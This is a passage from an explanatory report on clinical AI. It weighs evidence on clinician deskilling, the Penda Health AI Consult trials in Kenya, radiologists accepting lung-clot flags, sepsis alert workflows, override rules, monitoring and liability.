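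These results show that a model can teach beginners, who had little skill to lose, but not how long the learning lasts or what happens to a resident who uses a model every day for years. The design also encouraged effort, since trainees could always see the scan, had to give their own answer and could win a cash prize. He and colleagues contrast this with tools that supply finished work. In one study they cite, students who had used an ordinary chatbot to solve mathematics problems did worse once they lost access to it.

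### Colonoscopy before and after a model

The most direct evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. Doctors look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

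In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Once introduced, the software was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done in the three months after, on days when the software was off.

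The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop.

The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The researchers could not fully adjust for why patients were having the examination, because the reason was unknown for more than a third of them.

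The workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The study has no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* offers some evidence against tiredness as the explanation. At a Montreal hospital, the detection rate without AI was 39.4% in a doctor's first three examinations of the day and 40.9% in later ones. However, doctors in Poland may have hurried through every examination, including the early ones.

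The results with AI also suggest that more than deskilling was involved. On AI days, the Polish doctors' detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% before the software arrived. Pooled trials had found that such software raises the rate by about 8 points. A change in patients or working conditions could have lowered detection on both kinds of day. Or the software could have made doctors less attentive on both, lowering detection by more than its help raised it. After adjustment, the difference between AI days and the earlier period could be due to chance.

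The drop was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, the rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 male doctors, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops. Some of this may be regression to the mean, if their doctors had an unusually good three months before the software arrived. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), though they were too rare for a precise comparison.

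Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma after decades of practice. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had come to expect a prompt. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that clinicians practise a task less once a tool takes it over, and turn their attention to other parts of the work. In the published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the matter.

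### Later studies of the same question

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

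| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the rate after AI runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise, so the trial does not rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland.

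The result for the less experienced doctors is also hard to interpret because about 17 months passed, on average, between their examinations before AI and those after it, and trainees usually improve over that time. The trial had no comparison group that trained without AI, so it cannot show whether the software helped or hindered their learning. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations after the software was removed.

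The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors who use AI on alternate days may pay less attention on the days without it, then recover once AI is permanently removed.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) examines a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline there, and doctors with high detection rates improved faster. However, doctors may improve over three years for many reasons.

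*Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI and found only the Polish study. There is even less evidence about trainees. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI helped these doctors detect more adenomas while they used it. It names how well they perform without AI after training as the priority for future research.

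### Who will catch the model's errors?

A senior radiologist's right to override the model protects patients only while she can still tell when the model is wrong. She may lose this ability, or a resident may become a senior radiologist without ever gaining it.

This could happen under the rule that gives only juniors access to the model. In the previous section's example, the assisted junior missed 94 of 1,000 findings, and the unaided senior missed about 9 of those. Suppose the junior reads with the model throughout his training and his unaided miss rate stays at 20%, twice the senior's. When he becomes the senior, he will miss 20% of the next junior's 94, or about 19. The pair missed 20 when nobody had the model, so almost all of its benefit would be gone, even though neither the model nor the hospital's rules had changed.

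Override records would not reveal the problem, because if seniors override the model less often each year, the model may have improved or the seniors may have stopped noticing its errors. To find out which, the hospital could repeat the previous section's test every year, using cases the model is known to have missed.

Some doctors think the worry about losing skills is exaggerated. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade of The MetroHealth System recalls fearing that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Years later, he says, the technology had advanced enough that they could handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

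His example shows that some old skills become unnecessary, but only because surgeons found another way to deal with the complications. A hospital whose radiologists stop reading scans unaided needs another way to catch the model's errors, such as a second model that makes different errors. It also needs a plan for when the system is down. Eric Poon of Duke Health, also quoted by Tanner, asks which skills clinicians need to retain. For a radiologist who may override a clot model, those skills include finding clots that the model misses.

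### Measures to preserve skill

Hospitals have begun introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026). *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a US hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. Showing that a safeguard works would require measuring how well clinicians perform without AI, both with the safeguard and without it.

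Periods of unaided work are the most common proposal. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with AI switched off, in routine work or simulation. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, propose similar sessions for trainees.

After the software arrived, doctors at the Polish centres still worked without it in 47% of examinations, and detection fell in those examinations. If AI caused the drop, working unaided about half the time did not prevent it. Switching the software off can also harm the patients examined that day, especially if the doctor is inexperienced. Practising on past cases avoids this risk, although it takes time away from patients.

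Hospitals can also have clinicians record an independent reading before the model's advice appears, as radiologists did in the GEMINI and ScreenTrustCAD breast screening studies. This gives clinicians unaided practice on every case and the hospital a continuous record of their accuracy. But those studies tested ways of finding cancer, not whether the radiologists kept their skill. Clinicians may also read less carefully if they know help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which physicians' detection got worse when they expected AI support.

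Regular unaided tests can reveal a loss of skill, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. But testing one person reliably takes many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a radiologist's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, a hospital would need about 200 scans with findings before the change and another 200 after it. Pooling results from all of a department's radiologists would show a general decline sooner but could miss a decline in one person.

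The second experiment by He and colleagues provides the best evidence that a particular schedule can build unaided skill. Trainees who used the model on 15 cases did better on the next 15 without it. Nobody has shown that this works for residents over months or preserves the skill of senior clinicians. A teaching hospital could measure the effect on residents by randomly assigning them to practise on past scans with or without the model, then testing all of them without it six months later.

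## What happens in working hospitals and clinics, and which local rules matter?

Most of the experiments so far used written or past cases, which clinicians could judge one at a time. In a working clinic, the patient is in the room and others are waiting. A model's effect there also depends on whether staff see its advice in time, whether they have to respond to it, and whether anyone checks what they did.

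### A trial in sixteen Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, treat most of the patients. Penda's record system includes AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what the officer has typed. Green means no concern, and yellow means a moderate concern that the officer can open or ignore. Red means a serious concern and opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer doesn't have to change anything.

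*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (June 2026), reported a randomised trial of the tool at 16 of these clinics. The researchers gave 52 clinical officers access to it and compared them with 51 who worked without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit.

Six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, decided which patients' treatment had failed. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

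Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the trial did not establish a difference in either direction.

The two results can differ because the researchers randomised officers rather than clinics, and the two groups ended up split differently across clinics. One clinic accounted for 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the comparison group. Another accounted for 2% of patients in the AI group and 13% in the comparison group.

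Suppose that without the tool, treatment fails for 3% of patients at a clinic in a poor district and 1% at a clinic in a richer one. The tool cuts both rates by a fifth, to 2.4% and 0.8%. If 80% of the AI group but only half of the comparison group attend the first clinic, the overall failure rates are 2.1% with the tool and 2.0% without it. The tool appears to do slight harm even though it helped at both clinics. Adjusting for clinic corrects this, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment is less convincing than one visible in the raw counts.

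The written records improved more clearly. Experts rated 2,000 consultations. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes. None of the three intervals included 1.

Some of this improvement may reflect better notes, because the tool prompts officers to record more, and a fuller note can make the same decision look better justified. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear change in the particular treatments they looked at. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could be due to chance in a group of 315. Diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure did not improve either.

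The model cost about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower in the AI group. That comparison was not part of the original plan, and it leaves out the cost of building and supporting the software.

### Why 9,000 patients cannot settle a small effect

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. With about 100 failures in each group, chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about 14. If the tool prevented 10 or even 20 failures, the trial could easily fail to detect the effect.

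Detecting smaller effects requires far more patients. A trial like this one would need about 52,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%. This figure includes the researchers' allowance for similarities between patients of the same officer.

Differences in rarer outcomes are even harder to detect. In the trial, 14 patients in the AI group (about 0.3%) and 17 in the comparison group (about 0.4%) died or went into hospital. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 164,000 patients. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives a similar estimate of more than 100,000.

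A small effect could still matter. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the tool would prevent about 2,000 failures a year if the estimate were right and applied to every visit.

The reviewers attributed none of the deaths or hospital admissions to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare fatal errors. If the tool caused a fatal error in 1 in 5,000 patients, there would probably be one such death or none among the 4,693 patients in the AI group.

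Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, also says that better decisions may not improve the measured outcomes because many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up without treatment. An officer who withdraws an unnecessary antibiotic has made a better decision, but the patient recovers either way. The benefit of treating high blood pressure takes years to appear, and the trial followed patients for only two weeks.

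The comparison group may also have learned from the tool. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other. The trial began four days after Penda finished an earlier rollout, so some officers in the comparison group may have used the tool shortly before the trial.

### What changed when managers stepped in

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes that earlier rollout. OpenAI funded the study, and OpenAI and Penda staff carried it out. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, 57 randomly chosen clinical officers had AI Consult and handled 20,589 visits. The other 49 worked without it and handled 18,990.

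For the first month, officers had some initial training but no further encouragement. Managers tracked how often the tool's last response on any part of a visit was still red, which they called the "left in red" rate. They could compare both groups because the software also ran, with its output hidden, for officers without access. The rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so officers who saw the warnings were resolving few more problems than those who did not.

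In March, Penda began what it calls active deployment. Each clinic had a peer champion, a respected colleague who explained the tool and coached others. Managers sent officers their left-in-red rates, showed them how they ranked, and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. They also asked officers to type their notes during the visit, because a warning about a prescription comes too late if the patient has already collected the drugs.

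The rate then fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Independent physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the two periods. The table gives the relative reduction in errors among officers with the tool, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | First month, initial training only | Next seven weeks, active deployment |
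|---|---|---|
| Patient's history and examination | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

In absolute terms, treatment errors fell from roughly 57% of visits to 49%. The rate is high partly because the raters counted omissions, such as missing advice to the patient. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error.

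Korom and colleagues treat the larger effects in the second period as evidence for active deployment. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals supports this only for the patient's history (p about 0.04). The changes for treatment (0.07) and diagnosis (0.18) could be due to chance.

Penda also improved the software during the first month. Many officers had been getting its responses too late to use, so engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds. They also stopped it from asking for tests that the clinics did not offer. The later gains could therefore come from coaching, faster software or practice. The rate in the comparison group stayed stable, which shows that officers with the tool did change their behaviour, but does not show why. To separate the effect of coaching from the other two, Penda would have to coach a random half of the officers who have the tool.

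The later trial had no added incentives or enforcement to promote use. Officers followed the advice fully after 19.5% of 1,000 red alerts, partly after 57.3% and not at all after 23.2%. An expert panel considered 92% of the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and judged the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases.

So the trial might have found a benefit if managers had pressed officers to act on warnings. The rollout doesn't settle this, because its evidence on patients is weak. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients seen by officers with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer.

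### Five years of lung-clot flags

Penda's managers wanted officers to follow more warnings. Radiologists at a US health system did come to accept more flags from software that detects lung clots, but nobody knows whether they were right to. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 117,063 of the system's scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, which 389 radiologists signed between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites introduced the software between August 2019 and July 2022. It moves a flagged scan to the top of the reading list, shows an orange alert and highlights the suspicious area.

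Radiologists agreed with 84% of the model's positive flags and 97% of its negative results, but the two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common. In every 1,000 scans, radiologists rejected about 17 flags and diagnosed about 16 clots that the model had not flagged. The percentages differ mainly because the model flagged only 106 of every 1,000 scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the model's negative results more readily, but two readers who never saw each other's opinions would also agree more often on negative scans, because most scans are negative.

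Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of positive flags in the first year and about 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully, which would be automation bias. The table shows how either explanation could produce the same figures for 100 flags.

| | Learning | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| What the 100 flags contain | 88 real clots, 12 false alarms | 70 real clots, 30 false alarms |
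| Rejected in the first year | 12 false alarms and 18 real clots | 30 false alarms |
| Rejected in the second year | 12 false alarms | 12 false alarms |
| Effect on patients | 18 more real clots diagnosed | 18 people diagnosed with clots they do not have |

To tell these apart, the researchers would need an independent check of the flags, such as a panel that reread the scans. The study has data on treatment, later scans and deaths, but no such check. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also mention a third possibility, that radiologists went along with the flags because they or the hospital feared liability for a missed clot.

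The fall may also partly reflect changes in who was reading the scans, because three of the eight sites started in August and September 2019 and the other five joined between July 2020 and July 2022. The vendor also improved how alerts appeared on screen, which may have contributed. The figures in either column of the table imply that radiologists would diagnose a clot in about two more of every 100 scans. The researchers saw no such rise, but the monthly diagnosis rate varied between 7% and 14%, enough to hide one.

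Rejection rates also varied widely among radiologists. In the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected no flags, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Some of this spread is noise, because many radiologists read only a few flagged scans a year.

A better trial could separate learning from automation bias. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time. They propose measuring four effects. Suppose radiologists who have never had the model get 80 of 100 scans right. On their first day with it they get 84 right, and after a year they get 81. If the hospital then switches it off, they get 77.

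- The immediate effect is 84 − 80 = +4.
- The habituation effect, the change that comes from long use, is 81 − 84 = −3.
- The global effect, the sum of these two, is 81 − 80 = +1.
- The skilling effect, which measures unaided ability after long use, is 77 − 80 = −3.

Researchers running an ordinary year-long trial might report only the +1 and conclude that the model was of little use, although it helped substantially at first. A negative habituation effect suggests automation bias if radiologists accept more wrong flags, or alert fatigue if they ignore more correct ones. To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign some clinicians to have the model throughout and some never to have it. Others would start or stop using it at different times.

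In the lung-clot study, roughly 5% of patients died within 30 days, both before and after the software arrived. But emergency patients accounted for 56% of scans before the software and 75% afterwards, and the later period included the Covid-19 pandemic. These changes could have raised or lowered mortality enough to offset an effect of the software, so the similar death rates do not show that it was safe or that it had no effect on deaths.

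The effect on mortality would also be small. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite mortality of more than 30% for untreated clots and less than 10% for treated ones. If the software led to treatment of one more real clot in every 100 scans, and treatment cut that patient's risk of death from 30% to 10%, overall mortality would fall by 0.2 percentage points, from 5.0% to 4.8%. The researchers plan to estimate causal effects using the different start dates at the eight sites and the near-random assignment of scans to radiologists.

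### Who answers a sepsis alert?

A radiologist can usually tell whether a flag is right by looking at the scan. With sepsis, one person may receive the alert, another examine the patient and a third order treatment. Delaying treatment is dangerous, but so is giving antibiotics and large amounts of fluid to a patient who doesn't need them.

Duke University Hospital separated these roles when it introduced its model, Sepsis Watch, in the emergency department in 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak et al., 2020) describes the arrangement. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watch a list of patients at risk and phone the emergency physician about those at high risk. The physician decides whether to treat for sepsis, and the nurse then tracks whether the treatment happens on time.

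The physician therefore hears from a colleague who has already looked at the record, instead of getting another pop-up. But the hospital has to pay for the nurse's time, and the nurse has to raise a concern with someone who has more authority. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020), a study of Sepsis Watch, describes the tact and preparation these calls required, which testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed.

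Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which alerts the treating team to possible sepsis through the patient's record. A clinician authorized to prescribe then confirms or dismisses the alert. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied its use at five hospitals in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*. After adjustment, mortality among patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one confirmed it in that time.

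The system had flagged all of these patients, so the study compares prompt responses with late or absent ones, not hospitals with and without the alert. Clinicians may also have responded faster to patients whose sepsis was obvious, and patients with confusing symptoms may have been more likely to die anyway. Adjustment can only partly remove such differences. The result still gives hospitals good reason to measure how long staff take to respond, because an alert can help a patient only if someone responds to it.

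A hospital can also require a nurse to respond to an alert without giving her the right to refuse. *The Wall Street Journal*'s *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023) describes a cancer nurse in California who was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong. Her patient had leukaemia, which can raise the white blood cell count as an infection does. Hospital rules required her to draw blood after an alert unless a doctor approved an override. She feared discipline if she was wrong, so she drew the blood.

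One case cannot show how often this happens. It does illustrate a rule under which the nurse might face discipline for wrongly rejecting the alert, but not for an unnecessary blood test. A hospital could instead divide the decision by risk. The nurse could start blood tests or postpone them until a doctor had seen the patient, and only the doctor could order antibiotics. The hospital would then need a time limit for the doctor to arrive, or postponing the tests could cause the delay the alert was meant to prevent.

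### Access

Local rules usually start with who can open the tool. Penda enforced its rule through personal logins, but during the trial a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult. The researchers recorded 45 violations before they corrected the error. A hospital that restricts a model to certain staff has to check that the software applies the restriction.

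Patients also move between clinicians. In the trial, 306 patients saw officers from both groups, partly because of shift changes. If only the first doctor has access to the model, the next may take over a plan based on advice she cannot see.

Whether staff have to ask for the advice matters too. In the first version of AI Consult, officers had to click a button to get advice, and they clicked it in about 60% of visits. Penda then made the tool run in the background on every visit. Korom and colleagues did not compare the two versions in a randomised trial, but automatic checking covers the visits where officers would not have asked.

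Many doctors may not know their hospital's rule. *Daily AI Use Exposes Hospital Policy Deficit* (Yesil, 2026) states that only 28% of US doctors report clear policies on AI at work. The article does not identify the survey behind this figure, so the evidence is weak.

### Required responses

Penda's officers had to acknowledge every red alert, but in the trial they ignored the advice in 23% of the cases that experts reviewed. A required click can ensure that the alert was displayed, but not that the officer thought about it.

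Alerts that require a response are tolerable only if they are few. In early tests with users, AI Consult turned red whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. The requests for more history were reasonable, but meeting them all would have changed the officers' work too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Testing with users also showed that acknowledging one alert triggered a new check of the unfinished notes, which produced a series of pop-ups.

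Timing mattered just as much. Penda first considered running the check when the officer sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The final version checks each part of the record as soon as the officer moves on to the next one.

None of these studies randomly assigned whether clinicians had to respond to warnings. The Kenyan results support requiring a response to serious warnings, but only when combined with a fast tool, few false alarms and coaching.

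### Recorded reasons for an override

A hospital cannot easily tell a good override from a bad one unless clinicians record their reasons. In the lung-clot study, nobody knows why radiologists rejected 17 flags in every 1,000 scans. Some may have recognised a flag as an artefact, and others may have missed the clot.

But asking for reasons can discourage overrides. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, argues that if clinicians must justify departing from the model's advice but not agreeing with it, following the advice may seem safer than using their own judgement. Giving reasons also takes time. A nurse who dismisses 30 alerts in a shift and spends 40 seconds explaining each dismissal loses 20 minutes.

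Modi's article is an opinion piece, and neither it nor the studies above include a trial of override rules. A cautious hospital could let clinicians choose a reason for an override from a short list with one click, and ask for a written sentence only when an error could cause serious harm. It could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases in which the clinician agreed with the model. This would give clinicians less reason to agree just to avoid explaining themselves, and might reveal advice they had accepted without checking.

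### Escalation

The hospital also has to decide when a disagreement goes to someone else. Having a second radiologist check rejected lung-clot flags need not take much time. The eight US sites together performed between 1,200 and 1,600 of these scans a month in the early 2020s. At 17 rejected flags per 1,000 scans, that would mean 20 to 27 second readings a month. About a third of all scans took place at night, so a rule that residents must phone a senior radiologist when they reject a flag would lead to only seven to nine night calls a month across all eight sites.

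Some rejected flags may deserve that second look. Among patients whose flag a radiologist had rejected, only about 26 had another scan within 30 days. On that scan, the radiologist and the model agreed that there was a clot in 8 patients (31%) and that there was none in 17 (65%). Doctors had a reason to scan these patients again, and some of the clots may have formed after the first scan, so the share of all rejected flags that were correct could be much lower than 31%.

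No study described here compared escalation rules. In the Kenyan clinics, officers often have no senior colleague nearby, so requiring senior approval for every override would be impractical without a doctor available by phone.

### Staffing and workload

Hospitals often hope that a model will let the same staff do more. In the lung-clot study, scans per radiologist rose from an average of 5.3 a month to 10.4. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the software may have made this possible, but acknowledge that changes in staffing or demand could explain it. These scans are a small part of a radiologist's work, and fewer radiologists shared them in the later period. The study did not measure how many other kinds of scan they read.

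The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis rose from 3.57 to 3.72 hours. For patients with a clot, it rose by about 23 minutes, from 3.23 to 3.61 hours, although the software was supposed to move their scans to the front of the queue. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so reordering the queue could hardly have helped. A hospital that buys such a tool for its speed should first check what share of alerts arrive before radiologists open the scans.

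An optional tool can also fall out of use when staff are tired or busy. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week study in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, a decision support system that combines several language models. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency department units, only one of which had SHAKED. Expert reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

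Over the study, physicians' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% of the opportunities they had. Separately, each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a physician would open it by 28%. At that rate, if physicians used it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, they would use it for about 29% four hours later.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but hours on shift are not a measure of fatigue. Later in a shift, physicians may have had more patients to manage, or fewer new ones for whom advice would be useful. Fatigue within a shift also cannot explain why use fell over the four weeks, unless shifts became longer. Physicians may have lost interest as the novelty wore off, or they may have learned which cases the system helped with. Their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

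Automatic alerts avoid this problem but add other work. Modi cites research by McDonald and colleagues in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a heavier workload and more exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate. This association may not be causal, because units with sicker patients may have both more alerts and more tired staff. In the Kenyan trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes both with and without AI Consult, so a tool that interrupts only for serious concerns does not necessarily slow clinicians much.

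None of these studies tested a staffing rule, such as extra nurses to handle alerts or a limit on scans per radiologist. A hospital that plans to cut posts because it has bought a model is therefore relying on an expectation that these studies did not test.

### Monitoring after launch

A tool that worked well at first can fail as software, staff and patients change. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) cites an unnamed review of 12 studies of clinical AI. None of the studies described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the model after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight disappears when the software goes live, which goes further than the evidence. A study of how a hospital built and tested a model may end before routine monitoring begins, and 12 studies cannot represent all hospitals.

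Penda is one organisation that kept monitoring its AI tool, AI Consult. Its staff audited 100 cases from the first version before redesigning it. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues later had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024 (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). During the 2025 rollout, managers could see the model's input and output for more than 8,000 checks a day, and they investigated every report of patient harm.

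Its main measure, the left-in-red rate, takes little effort to collect because the software calculates it automatically. Korom and colleagues tested whether the rate reflected actual errors by comparing the tool's final colour with the independent physicians' ratings. The table gives the share of visits in which the physicians found an error.

| Tool's final colour | Errors in diagnosis | Errors in treatment | Errors in the choice of tests |
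|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

For diagnosis and treatment, errors were about twice as likely when the tool showed red as when it showed green. For tests, the colour did not predict errors, so managers who pressed officers to clear red warnings about tests might have achieved nothing. Physicians found an error in a third of visits where the tool showed green for treatment, and a clinic that reviewed only red cases would miss all of these.

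The measure also becomes less reliable once managers use it to rank people. An officer can sometimes turn a red warning green by adding a line to the notes, without changing the patient's care. Penda therefore needs reviewers from outside the clinic to keep rating a random sample of visits, including green ones. It could also keep hiding the output from a few randomly chosen officers for comparison, unless the evidence of benefit becomes strong enough that withholding the tool would be wrong.

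Managers have to look at individual officers as well as averages. By the end of the rollout, the tenth of officers with the lowest left-in-red rates had cut them from 20% or less to zero. The officers with the highest rates got worse again towards the end, even though the average had improved. Korom and colleagues suspect these officers had lost interest in the tool. They may also have been treating patients whom the tool's advice did not suit, which a manager could find out only by reading the officers' cases and talking to the officers.

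## Who is responsible for a decision made with a model, and does that change the decision?

A clinical officer at Penda is entitled to leave a red warning open, but a manager can still ask him to justify that decision. The right to make a decision, the duty to explain it and the risk of facing consequences for it are separate, and they can fall on different people.

### Authority, accountability and liability

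Decision authority is separate from professional accountability and legal liability. Professional accountability is a clinician's duty to explain and defend her work to her employer, her colleagues and the body that licenses her. Legal liability is the risk that a court finds her at fault and orders compensation.

A patient who sues a clinician in the US or Germany generally has to prove that the clinician owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury, according to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. A breach means falling short of what a competent practitioner would have done in the circumstances. US juries usually decide this after hearing experts from each side, while German courts rely heavily on independent, court-appointed medical experts.

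The resident and the emergency physician may decide at two in the morning how to treat the woman with the suspected clot. The senior radiologist who signs the report at eight is still responsible for it, and the patient might sue her over it.

A clinician can check a model only if she has the time, information and skill, and the right to reject its advice. Suppose a hospital has a radiologist approve the model's reports on the 600 clear X-rays in the earlier example. Unaided readings in the chest X-ray data took 176 seconds on average, so reading all 600 would take her more than 29 hours. If the hospital gives her two hours, she has 12 seconds for each. She can formally change any report, and her signature may make her liable for all 600, but she has little chance of finding the errors. The cancer nurse in California from the previous section knew enough to doubt a sepsis alert but had no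 right to reject it.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, notes that traditional legal doctrine places liability on clinicians. It adds that an opaque model makes it hard to establish what caused an error, which a patient normally has to prove. *Beyond the algorithm*, a 2026 review, reports that several authors want the law to spread accountability more widely as AI systems become more autonomous. It also favours written roles for each tool and logs of its use. A log could show, for example, that a radiologist had 12 seconds per X-ray, which would be evidence of the hospital's part in a missed finding.

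Doctors disagree about who should be liable. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of junior doctors held the clinician solely responsible, and 48% thought the clinician should share responsibility with the hospital, the developer or both. Nobody chose the developer alone.

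### Four ways to assign responsibility

Responsibility might also change how well clinicians decide. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on this question with licensed hospital physicians in China. The analysis covers 96 physicians, who each diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national medical licensing examination. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2. They could revise their answer only if the two diagnoses differed.

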